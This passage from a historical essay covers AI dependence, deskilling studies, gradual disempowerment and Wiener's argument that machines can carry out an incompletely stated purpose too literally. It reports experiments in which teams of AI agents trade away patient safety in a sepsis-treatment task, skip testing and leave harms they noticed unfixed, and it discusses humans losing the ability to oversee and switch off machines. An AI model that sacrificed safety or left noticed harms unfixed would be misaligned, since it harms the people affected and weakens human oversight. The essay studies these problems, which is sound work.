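The argument therefore needs a fourth premise, that people also hand over the work of running, checking and reforming the system. Asimov's machines fit this premise because they choose what the world produces and nobody can check their choices, whereas a power line does not choose who gets electricity. *Player Piano* fits less well, because human engineers and managers are still in charge and have gained much of what ordinary people have lost. When Turing suggested turning off the power at strategic moments, he assumed that somebody would recognise those moments.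 Dependence on AI is dangerous to the extent that people hand over that judgement too.

### Skill loss among AI users

The second premise is the easiest to test, and the best-known evidence comes from doctors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the tool, 795 from the three months before it was introduced and 648 from the three months after. As Zhou (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

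The study has no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool, so something else may have changed at the same time. Zhou notes that the two sets of patients differed and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, so tired or hurried doctors could account for part of the drop. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

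A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among less experienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the final rate was not significantly different from the first. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.

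The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the tool. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the tool much, since it did not improve their results. The trial also does not rule out a modest loss, since the data for experienced doctors are consistent with anything from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the Polish finding as an early signal because it comes from a single before-and-after study, which seems right.

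Experiments with learners have given more consistent results, but they measure something different. In a study of about 1,000 high-school students, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of them unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), these students' practice scores rose by 48%, but on a later exam without AI they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that an AI tutor designed to guide students largely prevented the harm.

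Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect among programmers learning an unfamiliar code library. InfoQ (2026) reported that the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers, and that those with AI help did not finish significantly faster and scored 17% lower on a quiz. People who asked the AI about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the trial, said this is a concern because people need these skills to catch errors and oversee the AI, which bears directly on the fourth premise.

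*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reported randomised trials with a total of 1,222 participants. In the first, people solved twelve fraction problems with or without GPT-5, and then everyone solved three more alone. The AI group got 57% of these right and the control group 74%. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because the researchers excluded people who had done badly on the first twelve problems, and GPT-5 could have helped weak participants avoid exclusion. In a second trial, the researchers screened everyone beforehand and the gap was smaller, with the AI group getting 71% right and the control group 77%. The AI group also skipped more problems in both trials, but the difference was not statistically significant in the second.

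Most of the AI users in the second trial said they had mainly asked for answers, and they scored lowest, at 65%. Those who had asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the comparison cannot prove that asking for answers caused the difference. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, has the same limitation. Participants who had requested AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help.

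These experiments mostly show people failing to gain a skill, not losing one. The control groups got practice that the AI users missed, and Liu and colleagues tested people after sessions of about fifteen minutes. None of the studies shows a lasting loss, and none tests whether a hospital or a software company could go back to doing its work without AI. Still, Forster's story takes place over generations. A society can lose a skill without any individual forgetting it if the people who have it retire and the young never learn it.

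### Why technical researchers gave dependence little room

Dependence is hard to describe in the decision theory that Yudkowsky and Bostrom used in the 2000s, because it involves no single agent whose choices a researcher could analyse and no moment at which a system fails. There may also be no faulty objective to correct, since Asimov's machines pursue the good of humanity as their makers intended. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, lists gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. A mathematician can try to prove that a certain kind of agent will resist shutdown, but it is much less clear what there would be to prove about a society that no longer misses the abilities it has lost to machines.

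Many researchers also expected progress to come in a sudden jump. If machines surpassed people within months, people wouldn't have time to lose their skills, so it was reasonable to work on the machines' aims first. The obscurity of the fiction is a weaker explanation. Critics mostly ignored Forster's story for much of the twentieth century, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books*, but Asimov's robot stories were famous.

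A few early authors noticed the problem, including Wiener in *God and Golem, Inc.* Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included a slow "whimper" in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or core values, and he warned that near-term choices might decide whether it happens. He was more concerned with values than skills. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a slow catastrophe in which machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, at the expense of what they care about. A year later Andrew Critch and David Krueger called for research on the side effects of many AI systems interacting.

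### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) took up the idea again and developed it more fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that people could permanently lose their influence through many small replacements, without any coordinated bid for power by AI. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The influence that comes from being needed is easy to overlook because people have had it in every society so far.

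In the older stories, the danger is that people depend on the machine. Kulveit and colleagues worry instead that institutions will stop depending on people. Forster had seen this possibility too. Vashti's son Kuno says of the Machine that "if it could work without us, it would let us die".

Most people can buy coffee because they earn money by working. If AI does the work, income stops flowing mainly to workers, and production follows the demand of whoever has the money. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. Companies and students also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, so the skills disappear before the machines are good enough to replace them. People might remain rich while losing their influence over the economy, or eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food.

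Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as ideas and customs that spread through human hosts. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which set a rough limit on the damage. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas to one another could keep such an ideology going without human followers.

States have had to bargain with their citizens because they need taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue often have less need to listen to their citizens, and revenue from AI companies might have the same effect. Human police can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and automating the police would remove both that check and the threat of revolution.

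Fixing one of these problems in the obvious way can make another worse. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but its citizens would then depend for their livelihood on a state that no longer depended on them. Aligning each AI system with its owner's wishes would not solve this, because people could collectively lose control even if every system did what its owner asked.

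One objection is that people would notice and stop. Kulveit and colleagues reply that anyone who holds back falls behind competitors who do not, and that companies will use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. This shows only that stopping would be difficult, and they think intervention is still possible, though they concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

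A stronger objection is that people can have power without being economically useful. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court their votes. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. These examples show that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But retired people live in countries that other people staff and defend, and Norway still needs Norwegian workers and officials, so neither example shows what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone.

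People might also keep their influence by owning shares in the machines. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's reply that English landowners held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The paper itself proposes AI delegates that would bargain on people's behalf at machine speed. These would help only if ordinary people's delegates were about as capable as those of companies and governments, and if people could tell whether their delegates were serving them well.

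*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises forecasts of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. AI development needs chip factories, power stations and working governments, which a society in serious decline might not be able to maintain. The 2025 classification of AI dangers makes the economic part of the forecast more specific, with a flowchart in which AI displaces workers until they cannot afford basic necessities. Much of its proposed remedy comes after AI development, in managing how society adopts AI and in meeting people's needs.

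Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. These figures would measure how much people had handed over to AI, but not whether they could take it back. To find that out, a hospital or a ministry would have to switch off its AI systems for a while and see how well its staff managed.

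## Technology as a social order that no one controls

In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977), a political theorist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed experiments in which people would disconnect parts of their technical systems for a while to find out what they depended on and whether they still wanted it. He thought these experiments were necessary because people had largely stopped directing the systems and had not noticed.

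Winner was developing a thesis known as autonomous technology, which holds that technical systems develop by their own requirements and escape political direction, even though no machine intends this. Forster's characters could point to the Machine, but in Winner's thesis what escapes control is an arrangement of equipment, organisations, rules and habits, with people working in every part of it. He claimed that people who use technology have less influence over its direction than the ordinary idea of using a tool suggests.

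### Ellul, Mumford and Anders

Ellul gave the thesis its most uncompromising form. By "technique" he meant every method rationally developed for efficiency, including advertising and personnel management as well as machinery. He argued that once experts can measure which method gives the best return, anyone who prefers another looks unreasonable, so the measurement determines the choice. Ellul wrote that the person choosing is then only "a device for recording effects and results", and that a machine could make the selection equally well.

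Ellul also thought that each technique creates a need for others. A modern factory ties up so much money and labour that its owners have to forecast demand, and the forecast is safer if advertisers can persuade people to want what the factory will make. Winner stressed that the people Ellul describes still desire and decide at every step, but by a standard they no longer question. Butler argued that competition forces owners to adopt the better machine, whereas the managers in Ellul's account hardly need forcing because they already agree that the more efficient method is better. According to the essay *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Ellul saw technique as the defining feature of all modern societies, whatever their politics. Kaczynski later drew heavily on Ellul's argument.

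Lewis Mumford thought that somebody was in charge of the technological order. In *The Myth of the Machine* (two volumes, 1967 and 1970), he argued that the first great machine consisted of people. Egyptian kings built the pyramids with simple tools by organising huge numbers of labourers under officials who passed orders down unchanged. Mumford called this a megamachine, and he believed that states with nuclear weapons and computers had rebuilt it with fewer human parts. He thought their subjects went along with it because they received a share of the goods and believed nothing could stop it.

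Mumford knew the older literature, and his second volume discusses Butler's 1863 letter. But a megamachine is a system of command, and no one commanded Butler's competing machine owners. Mumford also believed there was an alternative, a humane tradition of technology based on "an earth-centered, organic, and human model". He thought people would need something like a religious conversion to return to it.

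Günther Anders, a German philosopher who had fled the Nazis, argued in *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956) that people can now make things whose effects they can't picture, let alone feel. A bomber crew, for example, can kill more people than anyone can mourn, even a hundred thousand. He called this difference between making and imagining the "Promethean gap". He also described "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel when they compare themselves with well-designed products, because they were born rather than made.

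Winner reports some evidence that fits Anders's account, although he doesn't present it that way. A retired general who had taken part in war games at the National War College noticed that officers whose weapons killed at a distance were "much more willing to call awesome amounts of firepower into play". This is one man's recollection, and Winner knew of no rigorous study of the question.

Mumford, Ellul and Anders would disagree about what a change of government could achieve. A new ruler might dismantle Mumford's megamachine. If Ellul was right, the new ruler would soon be consulting the same experts as the old one and applying the same test of efficiency. Anders would doubt that any ruler, however decent, could imagine what the equipment was capable of.

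### Winner's reverse adaptation

Winner's main addition was an account of how people's aims change to suit their equipment. He called this "reverse adaptation", "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". It is the opposite of the order we tend to assume, in which people decide what they want and then choose a tool.

His clearest case is the American college entrance test. Schools aim to educate their students, including teaching them to write. Colleges want to compare applicants from many schools, so they rely on a test that a computer can score. The test leaves out writing because it lasts four hours and the computer can read only pencil marks in printed squares. Students and teachers learn what the test rewards, and many students spend much of their last year practising for it. Eventually teachers told the testing organisation that schools would not value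 writing unless the test required it. The test had changed what schools taught, although nobody had misused it or decided that writing mattered less.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton had already argued, in a passage quoted by Mars Hill Audio, that technique turns means into ends, so that know-how acquires an ultimate value. Winner went further by listing ways large organisations bring this about. They may control their markets, capture the agencies that regulate them, or look for a new mission when the old one is complete. After NASA had landed people on the moon, it proposed a space shuttle, new aircraft and trips to Mars. Winner thought the underlying argument was always that the country should not break up such a capable team. He also mentioned power companies that spent millions advertising luxury appliances while warning of an energy crisis.

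The NASA case is weaker evidence for autonomous technology than the school test. NASA's managers, its contractors and the cities where they employed people all stood to gain from another project and lobbied for it, which looks like ordinary interest-group politics. It's much harder to find anyone who wanted the result in the school case.

People can also make commitments without realising how large they are, which Winner called "technological drift". Someone who wants a car also comes to need roads and fuel. Winner, as quoted on The Society Pages, called such needs "the entire set of means to the means". Each addition makes the earlier choice harder to reverse.

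Winner's most dramatic example of lost control comes from Barbara Tuchman's history of how the First World War began. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm ordered mobilisation, then heard that Britain might keep France neutral. He told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the advance in the west, but Moltke replied that it could not be done. A single army corps needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, Germany had forty corps, and the timetable had taken a year to prepare.

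Tuchman found evidence that the army could have changed the plan. This makes the example more useful, because a lack of knowledge, rather than the railways, kept the Kaiser from stopping. He could not challenge his general, much as Wiener's Roman could not judge the advice of his Greek slave.

Large organisations also make it hard to hold anyone responsible. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to their deaths, defended himself by saying he was a small cog. Lieutenant William Calley's lawyers argued that he was a mere cipher in the army that carried out the My Lai massacre, while his distant superiors said they had not known what was happening. Winner noticed that both closeness to the killing and distance from it were serving as excuses, and he described complex organisations as "vast webs of extenuating circumstances". In a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing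 Technocracy*, he asked readers to consider "What governs?" instead of "Who governs?"

### Wiener on people who govern with machines

Norbert Wiener had already given the more conventional answer that people govern. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), he wrote that the danger came "not from the machine itself but from what man makes of it". He was responding partly to Dominique Dubarle, a French friar who had imagined a machine that could predict human behaviour well enough to run a state. Wiener did not expect such a machine to seize power, but he feared that a small group would use machines to control everyone else, or that politicians would govern by methods so narrow that a machine might have invented them.

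Wiener applied the same warning to organisations. When an army or a corporation uses people as cogs, he wrote, it makes little difference that the cogs are flesh and blood. This idea is close to Mumford's later megamachine. Wiener also told W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, in which a father wishes for a hundred pounds and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He thought a corporation, like a computer, could grant wishes in this way. His 1960 paper concentrated on machines that carry out a badly stated purpose, and engineers kept that framing.

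Wiener's reading of Butler changed along with his emphasis. In the book, he called Butler's claims "rather incisive figures of speech than scientific remarks" and used them to warn about human conduct. Ten years later, he wrote of a catastrophe that Butler had foreseen.

Under the earlier framing, the remedies were political. Wiener wanted a society based on values other than buying and selling. He expected industrialists to install automatic machinery wherever it brought quick profits and leave the public to deal with the damage. He thought Americans had plenty of "know-how" but too little "know-what", meaning the ability to decide what their purposes should be. His example was an engineer who bought an expensive player piano but was interested in the mechanism, not the music. Wiener took his concerns to managers and officials as well as unions, according to Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision*.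 By 1954 he was somewhat less pessimistic, after two large meetings where many managers seemed aware of the problem.

None of this required anyone to design a computer differently, since a machine could do exactly what its owner intended and still be dangerous if other people had no say in those intentions.

### The automation debate, 1962 to 1965

Work and public control became the subject of a national argument in the early 1960s. In *Cybernation*, a report for the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions in California, the social scientist Donald Michael (1962) used the new word "cybernation" for automation and computers together. He thought the combination was different enough from earlier machinery to threaten both employment and democracy.

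Michael's evidence on jobs consisted mainly of striking examples. The Census Bureau needed 4,100 statisticians for its tabulations in 1950 and only fifty in 1960. Automatic lifts had displaced 40,000 operators in New York. He also expected computers to take over much of the work of middle managers. He warned that Black workers were already losing jobs disproportionately, because the docks, mines and factories that had employed them most steadily were replacing people with machines.

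Michael's argument about democracy has held up better. He argued that government would need computers to handle complicated problems, and that most citizens would then be unable to judge its decisions. Releasing the data would not help much, because even if rival parties could inspect the government's programs and run their own, few voters could tell which program rested on better assumptions. Michael thought this had already happened with military strategy, where one side accused its opponents of ignoring the facts and the other objected that the calculations missed the moral point.

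Michael also noticed something very like reverse adaptation, fifteen years before Winner named it. Planners preparing for survival after a nuclear attack were concentrating on what computers could analyse. They had set aside how frightened survivors would behave because it was hard to quantify. Michael feared that planners would gradually come to prefer social goals that suited statistical treatment.

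Michael quoted Wiener's 1960 paper on how operators lose their understanding of the steps a machine takes to reach its conclusions. At least one early reader, then, saw the paper as contributing to an argument about democratic government. Michael was hesitant about remedies. He rejected a moratorium because science and international competition depended on computers, and he doubted that regulatory agencies would act before a crisis. Antitrust law also made it hard for private companies to coordinate.

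In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Robert Theobald, sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. The three revolutions were in cybernation, weapons and human rights. The committee warned that machines would "absorb an increasing proportion of resources" while displaced workers came to depend on meagre government payments, and it proposed an adequate income for everyone as a right. The warning anticipates part of the argument that Kulveit and colleagues made in 2025.

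The sociologist Daniel Bell answered Michael and the committee in The New York Review of Books in August 1965. He complained that they reasoned from spectacular examples and ignored the economy as a whole. If machines were rapidly replacing workers, output per hour worked should have been rising much faster than before. It had grown by about 2% a year between 1909 and 1947 and by 3% since the war, but the largest gains were in farming, and the rate in manufacturing was only 2.5%.

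Bell also cited ten federal agencies with 1,325,000 employees, where computers had displaced 1,628 people over three years. Most moved to other jobs at the same level, and no more than 2% of the displaced lost their employment. Government was growing, so it could use these workers elsewhere. Bell concluded that unemployment was high because total spending was too low, and he recommended more public spending on housing, transport, health and education.

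The argument continued that November in The New York Review of Books, where Bell recommended a book by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research. Simon expected computers to think and solve problems, but not to cause mass unemployment. Even if machines became better than people at everything, he argued, their advantage would be larger at some tasks than at others. Employers would use them mainly where that advantage was largest and hire people for the rest.

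Bell was right about the 1960s, and American unemployment fell below 4% in 1966. Simon's argument shows that people can still find something to do, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. Bell said very little about Michael's claim that citizens would be unable to judge computer-based decisions. The forecast about jobs was easier to test, and its failure made the political argument that came with it easy to forget.

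### Weizenbaum on judgement and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made that political argument from inside the field. In 1966 he had published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a person's statements into questions. It understood nothing, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues suggested that such programs might one day treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum was appalled and explained why in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

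Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* distinguishes calculation, which applies rules to reach an answer, from judgement, which also requires choosing what matters. Weizenbaum thought people learn to judge by living a human life, with a body, a family and the expectation of death. He allowed that computers might become very intelligent, but thought their intelligence would still be alien to human concerns. He therefore believed they should not act as judges or psychotherapists, even if they appeared to do the work well. He also objected to research on speech recognition, partly because governments could use it to listen to telephone calls on a large scale.

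Weizenbaum's military examples concern people who used computers to avoid responsibility. During the Vietnam War, officers chose targets with the help of computer programs they did not understand. When the United States secretly bombed Cambodia, officials had false records entered into the Pentagon's computers, which then produced reports placing the raids in South Vietnam. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later complained that he had become a slave to computers. Weizenbaum found this absurd, since the computers had only reproduced a deception that people had created.

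Winner describes another failure from the same war that did not depend on anyone lying. In 1966 the Institute for Defense Analyses studied the bombing of North Vietnam and found that the military could count the bridges and railway tracks it had destroyed, but had no adequate way to connect those counts with the enemy's ability or will to fight. The bombing had strengthened support for the North Vietnamese government. The institute's analysts then recommended a barrier of new sensors and weapons. They expected the enemy to overcome it, which meant the Americans would have to keep improving it.

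Weizenbaum also worried about programs that many people had extended over the years until nobody understood them. Minsky had pointed out that programmers may not know everything their programs will do, and so don't deserve full credit for the results. Winner replied that programmers might then escape full responsibility as well, and asked what would stop such a program from becoming lethal. The two critics probably didn't arrive at this concern independently, since Winner's preface thanks Weizenbaum, his colleague at MIT, for comments on the manuscript.

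In 1976 John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", published "An Unreasonable Book", a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book. He objected that the book's moral rules were too vague, and that vague prohibitions on research would give officials an excuse to suppress work they disliked. He also defended his claim, which Weizenbaum had attacked, that judges know nothing that people could not eventually tell a computer. Benjamin Kuipers, then a graduate student in AI at MIT, had more sympathy for Weizenbaum's moral concerns but thought that his harsh attacks on fellow researchers distracted from them.

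McCarthy's question is good, but it addresses only part of the argument. Even if a computer knew everything a judge knows, a defendant might still want a sentence from a person who can explain it, feel its seriousness and answer for a mistake. But human judges can be biased and inconsistent, and a defendant might reasonably prefer a fairer machine. Weizenbaum gave no method for weighing these considerations, so his rule is hardest to apply when a computer would clearly do some good.

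In his review, McCarthy grouped Weizenbaum with Mumford and Ellul. At least one leading AI researcher therefore knew this tradition and rejected it, so ignorance cannot be the whole reason later technical work took so little from it.

### Determinism, vagueness and what to build

The best-known objection to the idea of autonomous technology is that it exaggerates how much technology determines. If technical requirements governed modern societies, countries with similar equipment should have similar results, but Bell pointed out in the November exchange that West Germany, Japan, Sweden's neighbours and several other industrial countries had kept full employment for a decade while the United States had not. He attributed the American failure to choices about spending and prices.

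This is a serious problem for Ellul but less so for Winner, who rejected determinism. Winner later wrote of "technological somnambulism", in which people "willingly sleepwalk" through changes to the conditions of their own lives, a metaphor that implies they could wake up. His thesis is easier to defend if it claims only that large technical systems tend to escape political direction unless people keep working to direct them, not that they always escape.

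It is also hard to know what evidence would count against the thesis. Ellul's "technique" includes nearly every organised activity, so almost any example can be made to fit. Winner suggested a possible test, which was to estimate how much of the federal budget, or of each dollar that consumers spend, goes to needs that technical systems have created for themselves, but he said that carrying out such tests was not his purpose. The narrower claims are easier to test. For example, someone could compare how writing is taught in schools that prepare students for essay examinations with how it is taught in schools that don't. On this question, Winner relied mostly on educators' impressions.

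Designers may find Winner's lack of practical guidance frustrating. He argued that teaching engineers ethics would achieve little if they then went to work in an organisation that "mocks the very idea of responsible conduct". He may have been right, but an engineer who agrees still has to decide what to build. Someone who reads Wiener's 1960 paper can at least check whether a machine's stated purpose matches the intended one.

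Winner's suggestions included the experiments in disconnecting systems, which Nordmann discusses as "epistemological luddism", a way to gain knowledge by taking technology apart. In *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner dismissed the charge that he was against technology and asked where people should set limits to it. He addresses these proposals more to citizens and governments than to designers. System safety engineering, which treats accidents as failures of whole organisations, came closer to a practical method.

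### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Researchers can now study a small part of Winner's problem by experiment, because companies have begun to assign work to groups of AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that would decide which of 100 patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Doing both was impossible, because 28 of the patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95%, at $4,000 each, would bring the average to $1,080.

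Teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A model's ability and its behaviour when working alone therefore did not reliably predict what a team would do.

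The main explanation seems to be diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Coders working on one module often did not test the complete program, and those who noticed harm were less likely to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues estimated the sepsis gap across all the models at 24 points. The gap fell to four points once they accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, so these behaviours explained about 84% of the gap.

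That figure should be read with some caution. Another AI model was given each run's outcome before it identified the behaviours in the transcripts, which might have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. The same behaviours consistently explained the recommender gap for only one model. All the agents were versions of Claude, so other companies' models may behave differently.

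Neither review by other agents nor a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and permitted to change any part of it. This arrangement is a practical answer to a version of Winner's complaint about extenuating circumstances, though Srinivasan and colleagues did not take the problem from him. They cite experiments on bystanders in emergencies and Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster.

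In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different person while sharing something scarce, a harder case than teams with a common goal. In one setting, the agents of four to sixteen researchers shared a single computing budget. With Claude Opus 5, one coordinator serving everybody achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents that could message one another achieved 30%. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

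Better communication would not have solved every problem. In a simulated clinic, agents tried to find urgent appointments in a full calendar. When information about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams missed many deadlines, but in 80% of the missed cases some agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Clearer instructions about booking and following up raised the teams' success across all the clinic scenarios from about 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. In a group-ordering task, a rule that stopped agents from checking out before reading their messages was the more useful remedy.

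These results support the claim that reasonable agents can produce an outcome that none of their users wants. They do not test reverse adaptation, because the researchers fixed the goals in advance and no agent could persuade its user to want something else. The failures were also fairly easy to correct for someone with the authority to change the rules. Paliskara and colleagues point out that a shared workspace may have no such person.

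Adding a leader also raises Wiener's question again about who governs with the machine. In the computing task, the researchers told the lead agent to create the most total value. With further advice on ranking jobs, this worked very well in the smaller teams. But the plan with the highest total value may favor some users over others. In a real laboratory, somebody would have to decide whose work mattered most, and the people who lost computing time would have good reason to ask who made that decision.

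## Machines that carry out a purpose too literally

The lead agent in the computing task did the job the researchers gave it, which was to create the most total value. A machine can do its job very well and still produce a result nobody wanted if the person who set the job left something out. Norbert Wiener's 1960 paper in *Science* focused on this problem.

In this framing, the danger comes from a gap between what people want and a machine's objective, the quantity its makers build or train it to increase. A fast, capable machine can do harm without ambition or grievance if its instructions are incomplete, and responsibility lies with whoever wrote them.

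### Wiener's argument in *Science*

Wiener began by rejecting the common belief that a machine's makers can always step in and change what it does. He accepted that people might eventually understand whatever a machine does, but thought the machine might finish its task before they did. Their criticism could then be useless "until long after it is relevant".

His main example was a program that learns to play checkers. A simple program scores each legal move, using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, and plays the move with the highest score. Its opponent can learn its habits and set traps for it. Between games, a learning program also works out which weights would have best matched the games it won, then uses them in later games. The programmer chose the factors but no longer decides how much each one counts.

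Wiener concluded that programs that beat their programmers in this way had escaped their programmers' "completely effective control". That is an overstatement, since a programmer who loses at checkers can still turn off the computer. The programmer has lost only the ability to predict the next move, but that loss is enough for the rest of the argument.

A program that decides when to launch nuclear missiles cannot learn from real nuclear wars the way a checkers program learns from real games, because, as Wiener pointed out, enough wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from a war game, and somebody would have to write the rules for winning. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, the program might make choices that won on points but destroyed the country.

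Wiener then argued that to control a machine that is already running, people need both a switch and the knowledge of when to use it. He compared an operator without that knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his body, even though his muscles and motor nerves may be sound.

This led to the paper's best-known advice, that people who use a machine they cannot interfere with in time had better be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire" and not "a colorful imitation of it". The advice applies only to such machines, so people can stay safe either by stating the purpose correctly at the start or by keeping both the information and the power they need to correct it later.

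Wiener ended by applying the same reasoning to science. He compared fifty years of scientific development to a day in a person's life, so a scientist sees only a small part of the process and can hardly tell whether it serves the ends he cares about. Wiener therefore rejected the assumption that using new powers faster is always better.

### What the stories about magic add

Wiener had been using stories about magic to make this argument for more than a decade. In 1949 he wrote an essay on the machine age for an editor at The New York Times, who rejected two drafts. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes the surviving draft, in which Wiener predicted that machines would do what we ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do". The draft already mentioned factories that ruin their owners by following orders too literally.

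The stories in the 1960 paper illustrate different parts of the argument. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy makes a broom fetch water and then cannot stop it. The order was sensible, and the broom obeyed it. The story also shows that a remedy helps only if people can find it in time. Wiener added that if the boy had needed to look up the right charm in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

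"The Monkey's Paw" is about what people leave unsaid. The father who wishes for £200 does not add that his son must stay alive, because no human helper would need to be told. The parents then wish for their son's return, and when something knocks at the door, the father uses the last wish to send it away. Both later wishes rely on the same literal magic that caused the trouble.

Wiener listed the genie from the *Arabian Nights* among the stories of literal-minded magic, but it fits his argument badly. The genie has vowed to kill whoever frees it, and the fisherman survives by tricking it back into its jar. It is hostile and has plans of its own, and Wiener did not need to assume either about machines.

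The stories of the broom and the paw can show that taking an order or a wish literally could be disastrous, but not how often it would be. Their authors chose the worst outcomes, and in Jacobs's story a holy man enchanted the paw to prove that defying fate is foolish. In real life, people leave conditions out of instructions all the time and usually come to no harm.

### The bottle factory in numbers

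In Wiener's best example, which involves no magic, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener gave no figures, but simple ones show how the mistake works.

Suppose the factory can make 10,000 bottles a day for 10 cents each, and customers will buy 6,000 a day at 15 cents. Unsold bottles are worthless.

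| Bottles made per day | Daily cost | Daily sales | Daily profit | Profit after 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | $600 | $900 | $300 | $54,000 |
| 9,000 | $900 | $900 | $0 | $0 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $900 | −$100 | −$18,000 |

The machine makes 10,000 a day because its instruction is to maximise output. After 180 days it has a perfect score, the warehouse holds 720,000 bottles, and the owner has lost $18,000. He is $72,000 worse off than he would have been with the lower output.

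The machine's score, U, is the number of bottles it makes, and what the owner wants, V, is profit. Up to 6,000 bottles a day, each extra bottle adds one to U and 5 cents to V. After that, each extra bottle still adds one to U but subtracts 10 cents from V. If the old machinery could make only 5,000 bottles a day, "make as many as you can" would have been a good instruction for years. The owner could then ruin himself by buying better machinery without changing the instruction.

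In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener wrote that an inadequate view of human purpose had been fairly harmless only because technical limits kept people from acting on it fully.

The machine chooses the available plan with the highest U, while its owner would choose the one with the highest V. The owner's loss is the difference in V between these two plans. The loss is zero if the machine's plan also has the highest available V, even if U and V are not equal. A more capable machine has more plans to choose from, including plans nobody has tried, so past agreement between U and V is weaker evidence that they will agree next time.

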